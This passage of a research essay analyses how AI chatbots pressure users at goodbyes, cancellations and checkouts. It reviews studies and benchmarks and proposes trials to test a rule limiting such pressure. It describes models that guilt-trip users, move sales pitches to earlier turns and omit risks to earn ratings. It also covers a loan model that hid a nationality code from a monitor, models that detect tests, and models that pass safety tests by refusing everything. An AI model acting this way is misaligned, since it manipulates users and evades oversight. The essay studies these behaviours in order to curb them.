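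A small causal diagram shows how this would work for a goodbye. Picture the model's message with two arrows leading out of it. One arrow goes to how well the reply does what the user asked. The other goes to the user's guilt about leaving. From each of those, another arrow goes to the reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase. Guilt raises the score because guilty users stay longer and the company counts the minutes. For a message m:

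ordinary reward = R(quality after m, guilt after m)

path-specific reward = R(quality after m, guilt after a neutral reply)

Suppose that "Goodnight" scores 5 points for quality and none through guilt. A plea to stay scores 2 for quality, since it ignores what the user wants, and 4 through guilt. Ordinary training favors the plea by 6 points to 5. The path-specific objective calculates the score with guilt fixed at the level it would have had after a neutral reply. The plea then scores only 2 points, so "Goodnight" wins and the model no longer gains anything by making people feel guilty.

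A model with no incentive to make someone feel guilty could still do so with a clumsy reply, and this objective wouldn't penalise it. The method is therefore best suited to states that a system is unlikely to disturb badly without an incentive. It also needs a neutral reply for comparison, so it still faces the baseline problem and requires an estimate of how guilty the user would have felt after a message they never received.

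Deciding which changes in the user are off limits is even harder. The sentence about the bonus works only by changing what the user believes. If an objective excluded every effect through the user's state of mind, the model would get no credit for that sentence, and a tutor would have little to gain from teaching. Developers would have to separate guilt and panic from understanding, but the same fact can both inform and alarm a user, such as the fact that resigning tonight will cost £4,000.

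Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined a more general version of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If an AI can change them, it matters whether the person's preferences from before or after the conversation count. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Forethought's question about whether the user would be thankful in hindsight has the same problem, because a user may well be thankful after being thoroughly persuaded by the model.

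A cruder approach would avoid most of these calculations. Developers could exclude from the reward whether a user stayed, bought or cancelled after a flagged moment, and have graders score the reply without knowing what the user did next. The graders would still have opinions about what counts as a good reply, but they couldn't base their scores on whether it led to a sale. The model could still earn credit for influence at any moment the detector hadn't flagged.

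## Influence that builds up outside the marked moments

The strongest objection to the proposal is that much influence builds up gradually, outside any single moment that could be marked. Someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year may stay without being begged to. A shopper who has spent twenty minutes hearing how well a pair of headphones suits them has probably chosen before reaching the checkout. In both cases, a model could follow the rule perfectly at the marked moment without affecting the person's decision.

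### Four weeks of daily chats

Some of the best evidence on gradual attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A steering vector adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers used one to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from a warm one that joked and claimed to have feelings to a cold, formal one. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which that person talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

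In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people became sadder about ending their conversations over the month, slightly more so with the relationship-seeking versions. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may not have grown steadily. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also finished the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

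Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the version they had used made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. This fits the idea that influence builds up with repetition, but any effect of the single conversation may have faded by then.

At the end of the month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, although it took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. The researchers did not randomise people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others. Still, it suggests that weeks of ordinary chat can affect how much a goodbye matters to the user.

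*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 28-day study run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell 10.3%, and preference for discussing them with an AI rose 11.6%. Open-ended chats had a smaller effect in the same direction.

People can also come to agree with an AI more often. In the month-long study reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But the conversations also reduced belief in misinformation, so agreeing more often may have been sensible.

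### Losing judgement in real conversations

These trials set the length and frequency of the chats. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied how people use AI when nobody is directing them. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

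They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They assessed potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person truly values or did next. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

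| Type | What counted as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first type daily. The rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

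Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of usage. The rate was also higher when users were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Overlapping definitions may explain some of this increase, since a user who keeps asking "what should I do?" could score highly for both dependence and distorted actions.

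Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated, as the simulated crises did. In one pattern, a user suspected that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against them, Claude confirmed the suspicion, and the user built a larger theory on that, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. It would be hard to identify the exchange in which the suspicion became a belief.

The other two types were usually stable, with users returning for one verdict or script after another. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, choosing the emojis and telling users how many hours to wait before replying. These cases suit the proposal better, because sending a message happens at an identifiable moment. Some users immediately regretted sending the messages, and the paper gives "it wasn't me" as an example of what they wrote. Under the candidate rule, a model asked whether to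 send a break-up text could offer to wait until morning.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why.

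The study supports only part of the objection. It covers single conversations, so it can't show influence growing over weeks. Most of the influence it found also didn't obviously benefit the provider. Anthropic's summary describes people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it. A ban on sales pressure wouldn't prevent that, and the candidate rule explicitly allows the model to give advice when asked.

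### A week with role-play companions

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied when risky content appears during a day's use. They built a platform with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.ai, and 102 adults who had used AI companions before chatted on it for seven days. OpenAI's moderation tool screened 17,305 pairs of messages for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two researchers checked what it flagged.

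On average, the first flag came 13% to 46% of the way through a day's interaction and the last at 51% to 93%, depending on the day and the group of users. The stretch between them usually covered 30% to 60% of the interaction. Deng and colleagues conclude that risk tends to emerge after some rapport has formed and then persists, and that safeguards should operate throughout a conversation.

The timing alone doesn't show that rapport matters. If three flags fell at random points in a conversation, the first would come on average a quarter of the way through and the last three quarters of the way through, so the stretch between them would cover half the conversation. With two to four random flags, the average stretch would be 33% to 60% of the conversation, close to what the researchers found. The result does show that risky content appears at more than one point, so a rule that covers only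 one point would miss some of it.

The flags also marked content rather than influence. Most were for violence or harassment, including a participant's gleeful account of cutting off a fictional opponent's head. The group with the fewest mental health problems had flags in 24% of message pairs, compared with 6% to 12% in the other groups, two of which had only 10 and 12 people. *Beyond Her* is therefore a good reason to monitor whole conversations, but weak evidence that companions gradually gain control over people's choices.

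### How a checkout rule can move the sales pitch

The influence described so far builds up whether or not there is a rule for special moments. Displacement is different because the rule gives the model a reason to act earlier. Suppose the shop's chatbot from the previous section earns one point in training whenever someone buys the $90 headphones. Suppose also that 20% of shoppers buy them if the chatbot stays neutral, and 50% do if it makes a pitch at the checkout.

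The developer then bars the model from persuading anyone at the checkout. During training, the model sometimes happens to praise the $90 pair ten turns earlier, when a shopper is only asking about battery life, and 40% of those shoppers go on to buy it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reply credit for rewards that come later:

credit = reward now + γ × reward next turn + γ² × reward the turn after + …

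Here γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a sale ten turns later is worth about 0.90 points. Early praise therefore earns 0.36 points on average and a neutral answer earns 0.18, so training reinforces the praise. The model then behaves as required at the checkout, but two thirds of the original 30-point effect remains. This can happen without the model knowing about the rule or planning to get around it.

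A direct test of displacement would compare the same system with and without a moment rule, but some experiments come close. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues changed its tactic when they filtered out lies, though it didn't move its influence to an earlier turn. In another of their simulations, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who did it had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks to earn those ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Training models over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training.

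An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is closer in structure. A model first rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would turn out, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Because of this penalty, the model learned under ordinary training to hide a code for nationality in the rewritten application and then use it to make the decision.

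### Which incentives cause displacement

Displacement is most likely when a model is rewarded for something the user does later, such as buying, renewing a subscription or staying in the app. Some companies already train models to persuade over long conversations. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a price negotiation agent for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. In a test on 9,653 real customer conversations, the agent succeeded about 6 percentage points more often than the comparison system. Its training also included checks against promising too much, so a commercial reward can be combined with checks on honesty. In *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of AI agents negotiating prices, seller agents rewarded only for their own gain developed tactics such as false urgency and kept up the pressure over many turns.

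Pressure can also shift to unmarked moments without any reward in training. If a company instructs its model to promote the $90 headphones, and a rule blocks this only at the checkout, the model can follow the instruction everywhere else. A company might also test ten versions of its chatbot and keep the one that sells most, which could well be the one that starts praising the product before the checkout.

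Displacement is unlikely when neither the model nor the company gains from the user's later choice, as when a general chatbot advises someone about their job. Developers can also remove the incentive from training. The method in *MONA* rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, never for what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to control future rewards. In the headphones example, the eventual sale would not increase the reward for early praise, so the model would have no reason to move its pitch.

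This would not stop a model from flattering people if the overseer liked flattery, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, makes a related point about clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. A system that looked further ahead might avoid clickbait because users would eventually become disillusioned, but looking ahead can also make it worthwhile to change what users want. Neither a short nor a long horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

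User ratings, for example, are a short-term incentive that could teach a model to agree too readily in every conversation, even when it has nothing to sell and no rule about marked moments to avoid. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. Ordinary training may therefore have little effect on the problem.

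### Adding general limits

One reply is that a moment rule can add to general limits. Drivers have to take care everywhere and also keep to a low speed limit outside a school. Similarly, a model could have a general duty not to steer users for the company's benefit, and a stricter rule when they buy something or try to leave. This would deal with much of the displacement problem, because the early praise for the headphones would break the general duty.

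However, the general duty is vaguer, so a company will find it easier to argue that praise during browsing was just good service. The duty also doesn't cover attachment that grows out of kindness, or users who want the AI to decide for them. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a limit on how strongly a model seeks a relationship could help with attachment. This limit might cost companies less than they expect, since people liked the relationship-avoiding versions more over time.

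The second reply is that marked moments are easier to audit. De Freitas and colleagues could test six apps by saying goodbye 1,200 times, while Kirk and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers and a month. Outsiders also struggle to study long-term influence in real use. Anthropic says outside researchers must rely on analyses that AI companies choose to publish or on public datasets that may not represent typical use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

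This is a good argument for having a moment rule, but it doesn't answer the objection, because being harder to measure doesn't make influence less harmful. If auditors check only goodbyes and checkouts, a company has more reason to pressure users at other times, and a passed audit may reassure people more than it should.

The third reply, that companies could measure long-run effects alongside the rule, meets the objection most directly. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time, and it suggests studying users over longer periods. A company could check whether people want to use its AI companion more while enjoying it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues found in 23% of participants. For a shopping assistant, it could compare what people buy after whole conversations with and without a sponsor.

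Such measures would detect a problem only after it had affected some users, and tracking individual users means keeping the kind of personal record that Xu and colleagues want systems to discard. Surveys of volunteers and comparisons between large groups would avoid most of that record-keeping. They could show that a product makes people dependent and should change, but not which users need help at a given moment.

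For sales, the three measures together could answer most of the objection, provided the company also stops rewarding the model for the eventual purchase. Attachment is harder to address because it can grow without a sales target or any objectionable reply. A moment rule can make it easier for an attached user to leave, but preventing the attachment depends on how the companion behaves the rest of the time.

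## How the proposal could be tested

The proposal depends on four claims: people are easier to sway at some moments than at others, models can recognise those moments, models that recognise them then hold back, and users are better off as a result. Each could fail on its own. A model might recognise every cancellation and still try to talk the customer out of it, or it might hold back when nothing it wrote would have changed the user's mind. Each claim needs its own test, because a single safety score would not show which one had failed.

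### Trials that randomise timing

The claim about pliability has the least direct evidence. De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes, and Salvi and colleagues studied purchases, but neither group tried the same appeal at different moments.

The proposal could be tested with a micro-randomised trial, a design that health researchers already have. This kind of trial makes a new random assignment at every point where the system might act, rather than assigning each person to a treatment once as an ordinary trial does, so researchers can compare how the same person responds on different occasions. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to design such trials and analyse the results.

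Two recent trials show that the design works with language models, though both compared types of support rather than moments. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), software randomly chose each day which of five methods would produce a participant's motivational message. Only 54 of the 93 people who enrolled took an active part over the 28 days, so a longer trial would have to plan for dropouts. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI, and after each session the software randomly assigned one of four kinds of review. Students started sessions when they liked, so the number and timing of assignments differed between them. A trial of goodbyes would have to work the same way, because nobody can schedule when a user wants to leave.

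An experiment could compare moments by giving several hundred adults a chat assistant for four weeks and a $20 allowance, and letting them keep whatever they don't spend. In some sessions the assistant would offer them a $1 extra, such as a new voice. The software would randomise whether the offer comes in the middle of the conversation or just after the user says goodbye, and whether it is a plain sentence or includes an emotional appeal. Each version would have the same wording at both moments. The table shows invented results.

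| Share who buy within ten minutes | Plain offer | Offer with appeal | Effect of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-conversation | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| After a goodbye | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

On these figures, people are 15 points more pliable at a goodbye. The plain offers are needed because people might buy more or less at a goodbye whatever the wording. Extra minutes in the chat would be a poor outcome measure, since someone in the middle of a conversation would stay anyway.

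Goodbyes come late in a conversation, when people may be tired or have warmed to the assistant. Some of the mid-conversation offers should come late too, so that the effect of the goodbye can be separated from the effect of the time already spent talking. Most sessions should contain no offer, because people who get an emotional appeal every evening will learn to ignore it. The usual statistic in these trials, the causal excursion effect, is the immediate effect of one message averaged over whatever people have experienced up to then, so a trial full of appeals would measure how easily people are influenced when they are already used to them.

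Such a trial deliberately exposes people to manipulation, which limits what it can study. The stakes have to be small, and the researchers should explain everything afterwards and refund the purchases. Participants also have to agree beforehand to receive some messages that try to influence them, which may make them warier than ordinary users. Nobody could ethically test a sales pitch on people in a suicidal crisis, or withhold a helpline number from half of them. At most, researchers could compare two forms of help that clinicians consider equally acceptable. They will therefore still have to guess how pliable people are when the stakes are highest. The case for a special rule in a crisis depends little on that guess, because it rests mainly on what the person could lose.

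If the appeal worked equally well at both moments, there would be much less reason to apply the proposal to goodbyes and small purchases. The only remaining argument against pleading with people who are leaving would be that they have said they want to go.

### Paired tests of recognition and restraint

Researchers can begin testing recognition and restraint without human participants. They can write sets of conversations that end with the same request and differ only in the moment when the user makes it. For example, a company might have told its model to promote an annual plan, and every conversation might end with the user asking, "What do I get with the annual plan?"

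| Earlier in the conversation | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| The user is choosing a plan for a new hobby | Describes the plan and says whether it suits them |
| The user has lost their job and asked to cancel | Cancels, describes the plan and doesn't try to win them back |
| The user mentions having just cancelled a gym membership | Treats the question like the one about the hobby |

The gym membership case tests whether the model's reply depends on the situation or just on the word "cancel". Judges would use the clauses of the candidate rule to score each reply for pressure, checking whether the reply delays the user's choice, adds an emotional appeal or false urgency, or volunteers more than one fact.

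When a model fails, researchers also need to know why. They could rerun the conversation with a note that the user is trying to cancel. If the model then stops pressuring the user, it had probably not recognised the moment. If the pressure continues, the model is applying it despite having been told. Researchers should use a separate run to ask the model to label the moment, because the question alone could make it more careful.

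A developer who trains a model to hold back at goodbyes and cancellations should test it on other kinds of moments that were deliberately left out of training, such as when someone deletes an account or lends money to a new acquaintance. New examples of goodbyes would not be enough, because they would closely resemble the ones used in training. New products will create situations that training did not cover, and a model that learned to hold back only in the situations it trained on will not hold back in those. Outside testers should also keep some of their test conversations private, because a developer can train on anything they publish.

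### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that a model writes pressuring replies in 10% of ordinary conversations and 5% of those with a high-leverage moment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need a certain number of conversations in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 conversations per group. The total of about 860 is easy to run when a program simulates the user.

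This comparison wouldn't show that the rule caused the difference, because the model might have been gentler at those moments anyway. Researchers would also have to test a version without the rule. If that version writes pressuring replies in 10% of conversations at both kinds of moment, they are comparing a difference of five points with a difference of zero. There are now four groups, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

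n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,000

That makes about 4,000 conversations in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many again.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent of one another. Running one scenario 430 times would show only how the model behaves in that scenario, so it is better to write several hundred scenarios and run each once or twice.

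The formula also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge catches 90% of the pressuring replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured rates will be 13.5% and 9.25% instead of 10% and 5%. The gap shrinks to 4.25 points, so researchers need about 870 conversations per group, twice as many as before.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks already measure some of this. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 single messages designed to draw out six dark patterns, such as favouring the developer's own products. Three of the same models then judged all the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them.

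The rate for "user retention" was 77%. This test measures how companionable a model is with a lonely person. The messages come from users who ask for friendship or emotional support, for example after a rough day with nobody to talk to, and a reply counts against the model if it tries to foster a sense of friendship. No user says goodbye, so the test doesn't measure whether the model lets a person leave.

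The models in that study are also old. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to nearly 40 models, including reasoning models, and found manipulation risks in the reasoning those models show users. Such results go out of date quickly and unevenly. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, GPT and Claude almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request.

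*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of leaving. In this benchmark, one model plays a user and the model being tested plays that user's companion, in 1,300 settings that cover 13 kinds of harm. Across ten models, the companion behaved unsafely in 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average rate, 3.8%, and Qwen3-32B had the highest, 43.2%.

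Liao and colleagues correctly conclude that longer conversations expose more risk, but a companion that replies seven times also has seven chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, far more than the researchers found. Failures probably cluster in the hardest settings, which would make this share rise more slowly as conversations get longer. The researchers' figures are a good reason to test whole conversations, but they don't show that companions behave worse as a conversation goes on.

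Leaving is one of eight behaviours that the benchmark tests under "control", a category with 100 settings. If the researchers divided the settings evenly, only about a dozen concern leaving, and they don't report a separate rate for these. In the one example they publish, a drained and irritable user tells a bartender, Jordan, that they want to pay and walk home alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, playing Jordan, closes the tab at once and later says, "You're clear to go. Take care." The judge correctly rated this safe.

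The simulated user, however, sent four more messages while supposedly walking out, and accused Jordan of planning to call a cab. It had instructions to keep up the pressure and could not leave because the conversation had a fixed length, which makes this an odd test of whether a companion lets people go. The scene also takes place in a fictional bar, so it is unclear whether the same model would respond as graciously to someone who wanted to close the app.

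*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. It turned 26 existing and new benchmarks into 809 criteria and tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the helpfulness tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the harm tests.

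Models avoided soliciting further engagement just 1.7% of the time, the most striking result for this proposal. Each criterion had six conversations per model, so 1.7% is one conversation in 60. However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, and an assistant that ends a useful answer by offering to help with the next step might also fail. The result doesn't show how often models pressure someone who has said goodbye.

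The same benchmark includes a kind of paired test. Every scenario has a version for a teenager and a version for an adult, with the same goals. Models claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers. But the researchers also adapted the user's circumstances and the pressure on the model to each age, so they don't attribute such differences to age alone. A paired test of moments would have the same problem if researchers rewrote the final request to suit each situation.

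These benchmarks compare models, conversation lengths and user ages, but none compares different moments. They also test models directly rather than the apps people use, whose hidden instructions may cause most of the harm. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of six apps was smaller and simpler, but it is still the better test of what happens when a user says goodbye.

### Simulated users and AI judges

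The choice of model to play the user can greatly change the results. Liao and colleagues ran the same 130 settings on three companions with four different simulated users. The unsafe rate was 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. They chose Gemini for the main test because it exposed the most failures. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means none of their rates estimates how often real users get unsafe replies. The companions' safety ranking can also change. GPT-5.6 Luna looked safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user and slightly less safe when Luna did, although differences this small could be chance.

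Simulated users may also drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an experiment on ways to correct this, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Judges rated the simulated person after every four turns. Juneja and Lomidze checked each message before sending it to Replika. A second model scored how well the message fitted the character and the scenario, and the simulator rewrote low-scoring messages up to twice. They also began with getting-to-know-you exchanges, because a companion may treat a new account differently from an established one. An audit of goodbyes should do the same, since companies may save their strongest pleas for users with a long history, or for new users they want to keep.

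Even a convincing simulation shows only what the tested model writes, not whether a lonely person would have stayed. What a model learns from simulated conversations may also transfer poorly to real ones. Liao and colleagues trained a detector on failures from their benchmark and measured how well it found and named each kind of harm, on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 68 on new simulated conversations, but 19 and 42 on two collections of real ones. Different labelling may explain part of the drop, but a detector of high-leverage moments should be tested on real conversations before anyone relies on it.

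AI judges introduce errors too. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 83.3% of cases. When it scored the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. The human reviewers were an imperfect standard, since two reviewers agreed only 44% to 73% of the time on four criteria that several people scored. All ten models also failed every harm test in a set about intruding on users' plans, and the researchers want to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

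An AI judge can agree well with humans on average and still miss rare failures. Liao and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o's verdicts had a kappa of 0.78 with human verdicts overall, but only 0.11 on conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where unsafe replies were rare. Judges may also favour related models. Gemini rated 1.6% of its own model's conversations unsafe, while humans rated 4.7% of them unsafe. The difference is only about four conversations, which is weak evidence by itself, but Kran and colleagues also found that a Gemini judge was unusually lenient about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand.

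A paired test is especially vulnerable to error if the judge applies different standards to different moments. When a conversation mentions that the user has lost their job, the judge may label a neutral sentence as pressure, even though it would pass the same sentence in an ordinary conversation. People should therefore check a sample of verdicts from each kind of moment separately, even if the judge is accurate on average.

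### Models that notice the test or refuse too much

Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told their simulated users to act naturally and searched the conversations for leaked instructions, but they could not determine how often the models had detected the test. The theatrical users in these benchmarks probably make the tests easier to detect.

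One remedy is to take real conversations from people who have agreed to share them, and cut each one off just after the user says goodbye or asks to cancel. The tested model then writes the next reply. Because everything before that reply is real, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. If it applies much more pressure in these conversations than in simulated ones, the results from simulations probably understate how much it pressures real users.

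A model could also pass a test of restraint by being useless, for example by refusing to discuss any purchase or answering every sad message with a helpline number. Liao and colleagues instructed their judge to count declining or redirecting as safe, so a companion that declined everything would get a perfect score.

Any test of restraint needs conversations in which holding back is a mistake. For example, a customer who is cancelling might ask whether a cheaper plan exists, and the model should tell them. If a user says goodbye after describing a plan to end their life, the model should speak up. Researchers should report scores for these conversations separately, because an overall average could hide that a model avoids pressuring people but also fails to help them.

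In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study of ten models, the models that were best at avoiding harm were also generally the most helpful, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This suggests that a good model can do both, but it doesn't show that training a model to hold back would leave it just as helpful.

### Checking for displacement

If judges read only the marked moment, a model could score well by making its sales pitch earlier. In the headphones example, judges who read only the checkout would have given the model a perfect score, even though its early praise had two thirds of the pitch's effect.

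To detect displacement, researchers could run the same simulated customers through the model with and without the rule, score every reply, and compare the total amount of pressure and where it first appears. Liao and colleagues already recorded the first unsafe reply in each conversation. In the seven-exchange conversations that had one, it came after the companion's opening reply 84% of the time. If a rule about the checkout causes displacement, the first pressuring reply should move to an earlier turn.

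Scoring every reply also detects pressure that a model later retracts. In one of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' conversations, a frustrated user kept demanding a definite answer about a job offer, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user objected, the model wrote that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the advantages and disadvantages. Its final reply looked fine, but a real user might have declined the job before the correction.

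Even a judge who reads everything can't see some steering, such as when the model gives a true warning about four novels but leaves it out for a fifth. Salvi and colleagues' design avoids this problem because their software picked the sponsored books at random. Researchers could do the same with real people and a model that follows the new rule. If people choose sponsored products as often as they do in a neutral chat, the model isn't steering them in any way. If they choose them more often, the model is influencing them, even if nobody can identify the sentence responsible.

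### Whether users end up better off

Only a field trial can show whether the rule helps people. A company could turn the rule on for a random half of its accounts. Randomizing by account is better than randomizing by conversation, because a restrained reply on Monday may affect what the user does on Tuesday.

The simplest outcome is the share of completed exits: of the people who said that they wanted to leave or cancel, how many had done so ten minutes later, and how many messages it took them. The company should also record reversals, such as refund requests and renewed subscriptions. These are easy to misread. In an invented example, 1,000 customers in each half of the trial ask to cancel:

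| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the cancellation | 600 | 800 |
| Came back within a month | 60 | 120 |
| Left and stayed away | 540 | 680 |

The number who came back doubled, but 140 more people also left and stayed away, and most of them probably wanted to leave. A company could present the doubling alone as proof that the rule made people cancel by mistake.

A survey a month later could ask people whether they regretted the outcome. It has to include people who started to cancel but gave up, because a survey of former customers would miss everyone the chatbot had talked into staying. Some of those who stayed will be glad only because the persuasion worked. To identify them, the researchers could show people exactly how the chatbot had tried to influence them and ask again, as Salvi and colleagues did with the books.

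A test of the proposal should record what people do, as well as asking whether they noticed any manipulation. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, participants went along with the chatbot's steering most often when it used flattery (77% of the time), yet they flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. A rule could therefore spare people a lot of pressure without their reporting any difference.

The worst outcomes for users in crisis are too rare for most trials to measure and too serious to wait for. The company should instead monitor how often these users open the helpline link or say that they have contacted someone, and an independent group should be able to stop the trial if these actions become less common under the rule. Restraint about sales should not affect them, so a decline would probably mean that the model has learned to hold back when it should be urging someone to get help.
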